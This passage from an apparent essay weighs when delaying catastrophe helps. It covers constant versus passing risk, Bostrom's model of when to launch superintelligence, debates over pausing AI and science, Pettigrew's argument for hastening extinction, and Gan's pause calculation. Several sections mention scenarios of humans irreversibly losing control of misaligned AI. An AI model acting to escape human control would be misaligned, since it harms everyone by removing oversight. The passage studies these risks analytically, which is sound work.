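If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces the poorest year with a better one at the end. If progress itself causes the end, for instance through an invention that destroys everyone soon after its discovery, the advance removes the poorest year and adds nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. Halting progress for a year instead adds a year, like playing that track twice.

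Ord's examples of a fixed end are the death of the Sun, a supervolcanic eruption and an asteroid impact. His examples of endings that progress brings closer include nuclear war, running out of resources, and a slow decline through bureaucracy or decadence. He does not try to decide which kind is more likely, and he insists that he is not arguing against progress.

In the example, the end is certain whatever people do, so the halt that raises the total from 15 to 16 is a pure delay, which adds one more year at the present quality of life. The halt that lowers the total to 11 postpones only the improvements. To lower the eventual probability of catastrophe, people would have to slow some kinds of progress and not others, since a halt to everything would also stop the work that might make the dangerous invention safe. Ord thinks there may be a case for speeding up moral and institutional progress,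 and perhaps even for delaying technological, scientific and economic progress.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charitable causes, doubted that a messy and unpredictable world would behave like Ord's smooth curve. One commenter answered him with a random version of the model. Let q be the level of progress, which moves up and down by chance, and suppose that the risk of extinction in any year depends only on q. Then

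V(q₀) = B + P·V(q₁)

Here V(q₀) is the expected value of the future from the present level, and V(q₁) is its expected value from some higher level. B is the value people enjoy before they first reach the higher level, and P is the chance that they ever reach it. A sudden jump to q₁ skips B. The commenter concluded that Ord's result holds as long as P is close to 1.

That condition is too weak, because the jump also avoids the risk of extinction on the way to q₁, and avoiding that risk is worth (1 − P)·V(q₁). Suppose that reaching q₁ normally takes ten years and carries a 1% risk of extinction. If the future from q₁ is worth 100 present years, the jump gains one year by avoiding the risk and loses about ten by skipping the years in between, so Ord's result holds. If the future is worth a million years, the jump gains 10,000 and still loses only about ten. With a long future, even a small state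 risk matters far more than the skipped years, and a general halt to progress does a lot of harm by exposing people to that risk for longer.

Grilo objected that real measures can only speed progress up, not make it jump, and that people still enjoy some value on the way. The commenter accepted this but replied that going faster still loses part of B. Grilo also thought it very implausible that anything people do today could change expected welfare beyond the next few centuries, which would make how the future ends irrelevant to present choices. He has applied the same reasoning to preventing extinction.

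### A risk that never falls

*High risk, low reward* values one extra century of safety at exactly one century, and the derivation is short. Let each century be worth v if humanity survives it, and let the risk in each century be r. The first century contributes (1 − r)v in expectation, the second (1 − r)²v, and so on, which adds up to

value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk r of 20% per century, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r, or 4v. If all of this century's risk were removed and later centuries kept theirs, the first century would contribute v, the second (1 − r)v, and so on, for a total of v/r, or 5v. The gain is v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v.

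The risk r cancels out, so removing a 2% risk is worth the same as removing a 20% risk. A higher risk means more histories to save, but less time for each of them afterwards. At 20%, one history in five would have ended this century. Each of these now gets five centuries on average, including this one, so the average gain across all histories is one century. At 2%, only one history in fifty needs saving, but it then lasts fifty centuries on average, so the average gain is again one century.

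The catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually, so the safe century only delays it. Permanent measures also only delay it if they leave a constant risk in every century. Permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth is worth five ninths of one century. Cutting it by nine tenths is worth far more, 45 centuries, but the remaining 2% risk per century still makes the catastrophe certain.

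The result changes if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, removing this century's 20% risk is worth five present centuries. If it grows with the square, the figure is 45, and if it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space at a steady speed, 605. The eventual probability stays at 100% in every case. A pure delay can therefore be worth much more than its length suggests if progress continues during it, whereas a delay that halts progress adds a century like the present one.

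### A risk that passes

Removing this century's risk is worth far more under the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. A future at the lower risk is worth 9,999 centuries by the same formula. Removing the 20% risk raises humanity's chance of having this century and that future by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.2 × (1 + 9,999) = 2,000 centuries.

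The figure depends on how soon and how completely the danger passes. Thorstad's formula for a dangerous period of any length gives the following gains, in centuries, from removing a 20% risk in the first century alone.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
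| 5 centuries | 9 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 4 | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so they should do almost anything to get through the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever happens today, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy the time they have. If the time of perils lasts for fifty centuries, humanity is in the second person's position.

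Even in the most favourable case in the table, the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, because the risk of 0.01% per century never ends. Removing this century's risk therefore counts as a pure delay, and it adds 2,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Someone who thinks that only the eventual probability matters can avoid this result by setting a date after which extinction no longer counts as premature. If the date is a million years away, removing this century's risk raises the chance of reaching it from 29% to 37%. If every later century carried a 20% risk, the chance would be practically zero either way.

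As with the fifty years of peace in Parfit's case, the gain also depends on the danger ending on schedule. If people make this century safe by halting all progress, including the progress that would have ended the danger, the gain falls from 2,000 centuries to one.

Few measures last exactly a century. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán lets the risk vary from year to year and lets a measure last for any length of time. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years, until the next government repeals it, while a shield in space might protect the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years.

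In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, a measure halves the risk for five years. Without it, the risk would be 0.2229% a year for a century, or about 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. The example assumes that the universe ends after 10,000 years. The measure adds about 29 years to humanity's expected future. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.2229% throughout, the measure would add only two and a half years, half the time it was in force. So a temporary measure can do much more than postpone a catastrophe, but only if the risk will later fall for some other reason.

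### Moving extinction to next year

Grilo thinks the future is astronomically valuable in expectation but that no measure against extinction is astronomically cost-effective. He suspects that the easiest way to avoid extinction in a given year is to postpone it to the next, which would add one year and leave the distant future unchanged.

Grilo illustrates this with 101 possible futures. The worst is extinction this year, worth nothing. The next is worth 9 units, the one after that 99, and so on up to a future worth nearly 10^100. A measure that rules out extinction this year must move its probability to other futures. Most calculations assume that a fair share of it goes to the enormously valuable ones. Grilo expects nearly all of it to go to the future worth 9, because shifting probability to a very different outcome should be harder, just as carrying a weight further takes more effort.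 If so, even a measure that removed the whole risk would gain at most 9 units. He also says he knows of no charitable work whose measured benefits last longer than a few centuries.

A commenter replied that the chance of reaching a distant year is the chance of surviving this year, times the chance of surviving the next if humanity gets that far, and so on. Raising the first factor raises the whole product unless the later factors fall enough to cancel the improvement. The commenter saw no reason why success against extinction this year should make people worse at avoiding it next year. The commenter agreed that the effects of most actions fade, but argued that the effect that should fade is the one on how dangerous a distant year is for those who reach it. In that case, the gain in this year's chance of survival carries forward in full.

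Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% this year and 1% next year, and a measure removes this year's risk. If next year's risk stays at 1%, the chance of surviving both years rises from 98.01% to 99%. Grilo's argument requires that the measure only postpone extinction, which would happen only if next year's risk rose to 1.99%.

Protection against extinction may sometimes only postpone the risk. A quarantine that keeps a plague off an island for a year may leave the islanders just as vulnerable and the plague just as close, so that most of the avoided risk returns when the quarantine ends. But if diplomats settle a dispute that was about to cause a war, next year's risk need not rise and may well fall. Grilo has described a real kind of delay, but he has not given a good reason to think that all protection against extinction works this way. He said he does not expect people to get worse at preventing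 extinction, and without something like that, there is no reason to expect the later risk to rise.

Another commenter compared humanity to a healthy 22-year-old on a desert island who can reach safety only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. If she survives the week, she will probably live for decades, so a stronger raft could give her decades more life rather than one more week. As the first commenter also noted, whether humanity is in a similar position depends on the time of perils hypothesis. If the future is likely to be enormously long, the risk in most centuries must be tiny, and reducing it achieves little unless the present is an exception. Grilo does not think it is, and puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million.

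In Thorstad's model of constant risk, making this century safe leaves the next century's risk unchanged, and amounts to a delay only because the danger never ends. This differs from postponing a disaster by raising next year's risk.

### Will the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan named the time of perils. He thought that technological civilisations on many worlds might acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learned to control it. Some would learn in time and survive, while others would perish. Ord also blames a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology, and he hopes that humanity will outgrow its recklessness by becoming more prudent, patient and united.

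Thorstad finds this too vague. Cutting risk from 20% to 0.01% per century means reducing it by a factor of 2,000, and he doubts that ordinary moral or political progress could achieve that. If a country with 5% of the world's population started to care about everybody, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so unity could make safety at most about twenty times as important to that country. Patience is limited too, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. These doubts are reasonable, but the risk need not fall in proportion to how much people care about it, since a single well-enforced treaty might remove most of a danger.

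Thorstad also points out that the usual explanation for high risk now may imply higher risk later. Pessimists attribute the current risk to powerful new technologies, and future technologies will be even more powerful.

Parfit's remedy, settling other planets, would mainly help against natural disasters. Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, and total existential risk at one in six. The 2,000-century example assumes a later risk of one in ten thousand too, so it requires human-made risk to disappear almost completely. Settlers many light years away might have time to prepare for a danger spreading from Earth, but Thorstad points out that travelling that far would take many millennia. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every other risk.

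Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more precise, economic argument that treats safety as a luxury. People in a poor society accept dangerous technologies in order to consume more. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and a longer life matters more, so they spend more on safety. Even if every new technology would be dangerous without regulation, the hazard rate may rise and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one as countries grow richer. If people's enjoyment of extra consumption declines quickly enough with wealth, the hazard rate falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting survival.

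Thorstad calls an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for the time of perils, but he objects that it made consumption the source of danger, whereas the risks that most worry pessimists come from technology. He adds that safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their current model, in which the hazard depends directly on technology, withstands his criticism.

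His remaining objection is harder to answer. The model assumes that somebody chooses the best balance between safety and consumption for the whole world, but each country would prefer the others to pay for safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the earlier version, adds that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also mention coordination failures, and the possibility that powerful AI systems have their values fixed before anybody realises how dangerous growth has become. In either case, people might not get safety even if they were rich enough to pay for it.

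### Slower or faster?

If safety comes from wealth and technology, slowing progress may be the wrong way to seek it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, humanity passes through levels of technology in order, and each level has its own hazard rate. The risk at each level is its hazard rate times the years humanity spends there, so moving through the levels twice as fast halves that risk.

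A general slowdown therefore raises the eventual probability of catastrophe if technology will one day make the world safe. If it never will, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping forever is the worst policy, because the hazard rate then never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

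In one simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, while a ten-year standstill at today's hazard rate lowers it by roughly the same amount.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* wonders whether faster technological progress is still wise if the worst danger lies far ahead, and suspects that the argument for it fails if the peak in risk is high enough. In the basic model the argument still holds, because people have to pass through the peak at any speed, and a higher peak gives them more reason to do so quickly. The worry better supports using the time before the peak to lower it, which is impossible in the basic model because each level of technology has a fixed hazard rate.

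Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a case in which technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while laws and protective tools that do not depend on it improve every year. The total risk is finite if technology advances slowly enough for protection to stay ahead, but if it advances too fast, the total is infinite and catastrophe becomes certain. Delaying technology can then lower the eventual probability of catastrophe, because protection keeps improving during the delay, while the danger grows only as technology advances.

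Slowing down can also reduce step risk if rushing makes each step more dangerous. A scientist who has to supervise twenty dangerous experiments at once may make mistakes that she would avoid with ten. If each experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, the pace makes no difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent the effect of speed with an exponent, ζ. The hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, so the total risk over a given stretch of progress is proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ − 1.

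If yearly risk is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, halving the speed leaves the total risk unchanged when ζ is 1. When ζ is 2, the yearly risk falls to a quarter but lasts twice as long, so the total falls by half. When ζ is 0.5, the total rises by 41%. Precautions that cover many experiments at once favour speed. For example, monitoring sewage for new pathogens costs the same whether it protects against accidents in one laboratory or two. Safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy does not have this advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim to know which kind of precaution matters more.

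Stopping before the next experiment would be the safest policy if step risk were the only danger, but the world already contains nuclear weapons, so stopping would leave people with a state risk that never ends. *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), an essay on business strategy, quotes a newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper on this trade-off. If step risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, the safest pace may be limited, but it is above zero if there is any state risk. In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the safest rate of technological growth "may easily be high".

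None of this rules out delaying one dangerous technology while other progress continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies to changes in the pace of progress as a whole, and they think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also expect much of the benefit of growth to come from regulation, because richer societies can afford stricter rules.

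## Can a delay do more harm than good?

A delay can do harm by postponing something people want or by making a catastrophe more likely to happen eventually. In the sum for the value of a delay, the first harm is the loss from waiting, and the second makes the gain in safety negative.

Superintelligent AI might kill everyone or cure most diseases, so both rushing and delaying it could do great harm. In 2003 Bostrom thought that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he usually recommends waiting a few years at most, because he now asks what would be best for people who are already alive.

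### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent system could develop treatments that reverse ageing.

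His simplest sum compares launching such a system now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

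(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom does not present this as a reason to accept a 97% risk, since people can also launch later, when the risk may be lower. He calculates from a person-affecting view and leaves out future generations. He sets aside the impersonal question for later work, along with what he calls arcane matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

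The 97% depends on a successful launch adding many centuries of life, and on giving those distant years full weight. If the launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If people instead discount the future years of their own lives at 3% a year, Bostrom's middle assumption in later models, the 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as the 40, and the highest acceptable risk is about 44%. It rises to 72% if life after the launch would also be twice as good.

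### The best date

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom models this with a yearly death rate m₀ of 1 in 40 before the launch and m₁ of 1 in 1,400 after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone, P(t), shrinks by a fixed fraction each year. The expected remaining life of a person alive today, if the launch comes after t years, is

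E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − P(t))/m₁

The left-hand term counts the years before the launch, and the right-hand term counts the years after it for people who live to see the launch and survive it. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). A higher initial risk lengthens the wait but does not change this level.

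| Relative fall in risk per year | Launch once the risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, but enough to justify waiting. If safety improves very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it hardly improves, people die during the wait for little gain. Even when a long wait makes sense, the best time to launch under the model still carries a large risk of killing everyone, 19% if safety improves by 10% a year.

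Discounting makes people more cautious, because the centuries after a launch count for less while dying soon counts almost in full. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting at 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9 years to 11. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, waiting also postpones the better life, so impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner. In the same example, making life twice as good afterwards shortens the wait to about 7 years. However good life afterwards would be, even 10,000 times as good, the acceptable risk in this example never exceeds about 34%, because people who care mostly about reaching the better life have a reason to make the launch safer.

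Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom uses a formula from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so a person would want about a 60% chance of doubling before accepting the bet. Using this formula in the now-or-never calculation lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. He also considers a "full cup" view, on which years beyond about seventy add little. That view would make the best wait considerably longer, but he rejects it because the illness and loneliness that now come with old age may be the main reason people value it less.

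His final recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on safety research progressing unevenly. Before a superintelligent system is possible, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system itself, he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, slower progress for about a year, and eventually very little. The most useful pause would therefore come after developers have the capability but before they deploy it fully, and it would usually last between a few months and a few years. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach that point sooner.

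The best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch, and some would die before a late one. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait further.

### One percentage point a year

A rule of thumb for pausing AI is that each year of delay must cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point to make up for that year's deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If a superintelligent system would have saved them, their deaths are roughly as bad for people now alive as a 0.8-point increase in the chance that everyone dies. The system would save them only if the launch went well, so if the launch carries a 20% risk of extinction, the break-even figure is closer to 0.6 points.

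Bostrom's model requires a larger fall in risk to justify a delay. At a 20% risk, another year of waiting is worthwhile in his model only if the risk falls by about 1.9 percentage points. The model assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life but is about three times the actual death rate, because most people are young. It therefore probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. The error matters less for a delay of several decades, since today's young people would grow old during it.

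The rule also assumes that only superintelligence could save these people. One critic, in an online discussion of the paper, complained that it treated other ways of extending life as a side issue. Bostrom does include them in some calculations. He says that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now.

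People who take the impersonal view, which gives full weight to future generations, reject the rule because Bostrom's 2003 figure allows ten million years of delay, instead of one year, for each percentage point of risk reduction. Someone unsure which view is right has to decide how much weight to give each. Because the figures are so far apart, even a little weight on the impersonal view could favour a much longer wait.

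### What the patients want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is angry that Bostrom published the person-affecting analysis and left the impersonal one for later. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from one particular ethical view. Häggström adds that the impersonal analysis may never appear if a misaligned AI destroys everything first.

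Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He does not expect the average person to accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He himself cares about future generations, and the calculation omits this preference even though he is an existing person. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

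Commenters in the online discussion raised similar objections. One noted that the planner in the surgery comparison decides on the operation without asking the patient, and that existing people want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better view and deserves separate study. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on remote generations. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive has a good life.

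This is a good answer, but it might change the result less than the critics hope. If each person cared as much about humanity's survival as about their own long life, extinction would be twice as bad for them. A year of delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only half as much as before, or about 0.3 percentage points when the risk is 20%. That would justify longer delays, but nowhere near ten million years. The consent objection does not depend on these figures, because a gamble can be good for people on average and still be wrong to impose on those who refuse it.

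### Other dangers during the wait

The impersonal question has at least a rough answer. Suppose that what matters is whether humanity reaches a long future, so that neither individual deaths nor the years before the launch make a noticeable difference. Waiting then costs only the background risk. If b is the yearly background risk and a successful launch would end it, people should wait until

r·P = b·(1 − P)

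At that point, the yearly gain in AI safety no longer exceeds the yearly chance of losing the future in some other way.

If an AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 29 years, which reduces the total risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 4%. If the background risk were 1% a year, the best wait would be about eight years, and the total risk would still be nearly 16%. For the same rate of progress, the best wait in the person-affecting model was eight months, with a launch at a 19% risk.

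These long waits require safety work to continue at the same pace for decades, which Bostrom doubts. He also thinks that the world may become more dangerous as AI approaches superintelligence, because weaker systems could help people make biological weapons or run swarms of armed drones, or could contribute to an accidental major war. A pause would keep the world at that stage for longer.

A pause can also raise the risk from AI. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes. If governments paused too early, with no apparent benefit, they might be less willing to pause when it would be useful. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. He thinks the danger depends on who pauses. A company that uses its lead over competitors to pause has to resume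 when they catch up, but a strict worldwide ban has no such limit on how long it lasts.

### Pauses that never end

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett worried mainly about this last possibility. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Some moratoriums have been short, such as the one scientists adopted on recombinant DNA research in 1974. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

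Barnett expected a pause on AI to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. A longer pause would also allow a larger jump in capabilities when it ended, which would make governments more reluctant to end it.

Bostrom describes another way this could happen. Decision-makers could put off the launch each time a new date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but stands at the edge of the cold water thinking "not yet". Even perfectly consistent decision-makers could delay indefinitely, because the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By the time those decades had passed, others like them would be in charge. He expects competition to prevent this unless a single company or international body controls the timing.

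Barnett also doubted that governments could keep up a long pause without a world government. Computing has halved in price every two to three years, so even a ban that made hardware ten times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade. More efficient training methods would lower the cost further, and stopping research on them might require a global police state. Such a regime might outlast the pause and damage lives and institutions long afterwards.

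One commenter replied that countries would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, so calling for a pause hardly makes such rule more likely. Another said supporters of a pause want strict rules on dangerous systems, with exceptions for any that developers can show to be safe. Both replies are reasonable, but a pause that countries abandon provides less time than its supporters hoped, and the exceptions help only if someone finds a way to show that a system is safe.

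A pause on advanced AI that never ended could itself be an existential catastrophe. If humanity needs advanced AI to achieve most of what its future could contain, giving it up forever would destroy most of the future's value without killing anyone. An estimate of the chance that a catastrophe ever happens should therefore include the chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% but had a 10% chance of becoming permanent. The total risk of existential catastrophe would then be 23.5%, and the pause would do more harm than good.

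### A year without science

Delaying science as a whole does similar harm. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) models a one-year pause in all science. Science raises incomes and lengthens lives, but it may soon allow small groups to engineer deadly viruses. The pause would postpone this danger, which he expects to begin in the late 2030s, by one year.

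Clancy introduces the model with a parent who can delay the danger just before a child is born. Let d be the extra yearly chance of dying. One more dangerous year reduces the child's expected lifetime by a fraction d, and the grandchild's by the same fraction, because a child who dies early will have no children. A year of science would improve the grandchild's life by about 0.13% through higher income and 0.26% through better health. The harm equals the benefit when 2d is 0.39%, so the break-even value of d is about 0.2%. His fuller models put it between 0.13% and 0.15%, which is somewhat worse than repeating covid-19's 2021 death toll every year.

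Clancy takes estimates of the actual danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting near-term events, and the rest were specialists in those risks. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra yearly death rate of about 0.002%, and the specialists' answers about 0.04%. Both are well below the break-even figure, so if extinction is impossible, pausing science does more harm than good.

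With extinction included, the result depends on the value of the long future, which Clancy measures in years of the whole world's present well-being. The ranges below come from two ways of modelling health.

| Forecasters | Yearly risk of extinction from engineered viruses | A pause is better if the long future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
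| Specialists | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years |

If the long future is worth a million present years, the pause is better on either forecast. The pause sacrifices significant benefits, since on the superforecasters' figures a year of science is worth between 11 and 53 days of well-being for everybody on Earth. But a 1-in-625,000 chance of losing a future worth a million years is an expected loss of more than a year and a half.

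In this model, the pause lowers the eventual probability of extinction because it delays the start of the danger but not its end. Clancy assumes that something outside ordinary academic science, such as transformative AI, will end the danger. If science itself has to provide the protection, a pause also delays the end, and the gain in safety may disappear. He finds this plausible because medical researchers responded quickly to AIDS and covid-19. If scientists have already published the dangerous discoveries, a pause does harm and brings no benefit.

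He leans towards the superforecasters and puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%. He admits that even a chance this small could decide the matter if enough were at stake. But on his estimates, it is equally likely that the danger is just as high and faster science reduces it. For someone who cares mostly about the long future, these two possibilities may nearly cancel out, leaving it unclear whether a pause in science would raise or lower the eventual probability of catastrophe.

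### Preferring an earlier end

In all these calculations, extinction is the worst thing that could happen. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a future worse than extinction. He addresses longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. His model has four outcomes, each valued in years of extremely happy human life.

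| Outcome | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long mediocre or shorter happy future | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable future | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other outcomes in proportion. The donation's expected value is then about a billion years of extremely happy life, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

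Pettigrew argues that people may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. A birdwatcher might prefer seeing 35 new species for certain to an even chance of seeing 100 or none. To describe this preference, he uses a decision theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which transforms the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For this birdwatcher, a chance p counts as p^1.5. If she judges humanity's future in the same way, the long happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the long miserable one about 15 in 100 million. Making both more likely then does more harm than good, so she should prefer to hasten extinction.

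Pettigrew thinks that this may apply even to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines a climber leading seven others, all roped together, who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous slope. Five of the eight would attempt it and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because decisions that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Many readers will conclude that something must be wrong with the longtermist's values or with judging acts by their consequences. Pettigrew does not say which conclusion is right.

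The argument assumes that suffering can be as bad as happiness is good, that a miserable future could be as long and as populous as a happy one, and that preventing extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion. It might not apply to a measure that also made miserable futures less likely. The result also depends heavily on the figures. If the chance of the long miserable future were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the same birdwatcher should try to prevent extinction. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten.

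Even with his original figures, the argument counts against productive delay, which also lowers the eventual probability of extinction, but not against pure delay. If extinction came ten years later and nothing else changed, people would gain ten years of reasonably good life, and the long miserable future would be no more likely than before. In this model, a risk-averse longtermist should therefore welcome a pure delay.

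## What must the gained time be used for, and how could anyone tell that it worked?

A delay can lower the eventual probability of catastrophe if people use the time well, but nobody can be sure in advance that they will. Suppose a new technology carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and successful preparation would cut this to 15%. Waiting for the preparation adds 0.2 percentage points of background risk. If q is the chance that the preparation succeeds, the total risk in percentage points is

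20 − 5q + 0.2

The delay therefore lowers the total risk if q is more than 4%, so even a research programme with a one-in-twenty chance of success would justify the wait. If nobody prepares, q is zero and the delay raises the total risk to 20.2%.

The break-even chance is higher if waiting is more dangerous. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate about pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a more than 50% chance that a world without advanced AI ends up dead or in steep decline within a century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7% a year. If all of it counted as background risk, a two-year delay would add 1.4 percentage points of risk, and the preparation would need a better than 28% chance of success. But Alexander expects these dangers to take a few generations to reach a crisis, and he thinks short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

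The value of the time also depends on how many people use it. One participant in an online discussion about buying time for AI safety supposed that 300 researchers were working on the problem. The average researcher would then contribute about 0.3% of each year's progress. Someone who spent the year trying to delay dangerous AI instead would match that contribution by delaying it for little more than a day, or for three hours if there were 3,000 researchers.

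### What a month of waiting is worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates the value of a pause for an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its models more powerful. Gan takes the scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

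The company faces a state risk for as long as it operates a dangerous model, and a step risk each time it develops a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion, and it keeps protecting people as the models improve.

The simplest case is a pause after which the company resumes exactly the path it would have followed, with the same speed at each level of capability. The saving per month of pause is then

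m·A − w

Here A is the total hazard over the rest of the period, m is the monthly rate at which safety research reduces it, and w is the monthly hazard of staying with the current model. A starts at 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% risk. With m at 0.086 and w at about 0.002, a pause initially lowers the total hazard by a net 0.117 per month. A one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, and a one-year pause lowers it to 40%.

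The 40% is an assumption, however. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to about that level, and Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would reduce it to the same level. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

The formula is more useful for finding how productive the research has to be. At the start, a pause breaks even if a month of research removes about 0.17% of the later danger, a fiftieth of the assumed rate. The threshold is this low because the first model is not very dangerous and nearly all the danger lies ahead. But if the researchers learn nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds state risk. That makes the catastrophe more likely, so the pause is slightly worse than a pure delay.

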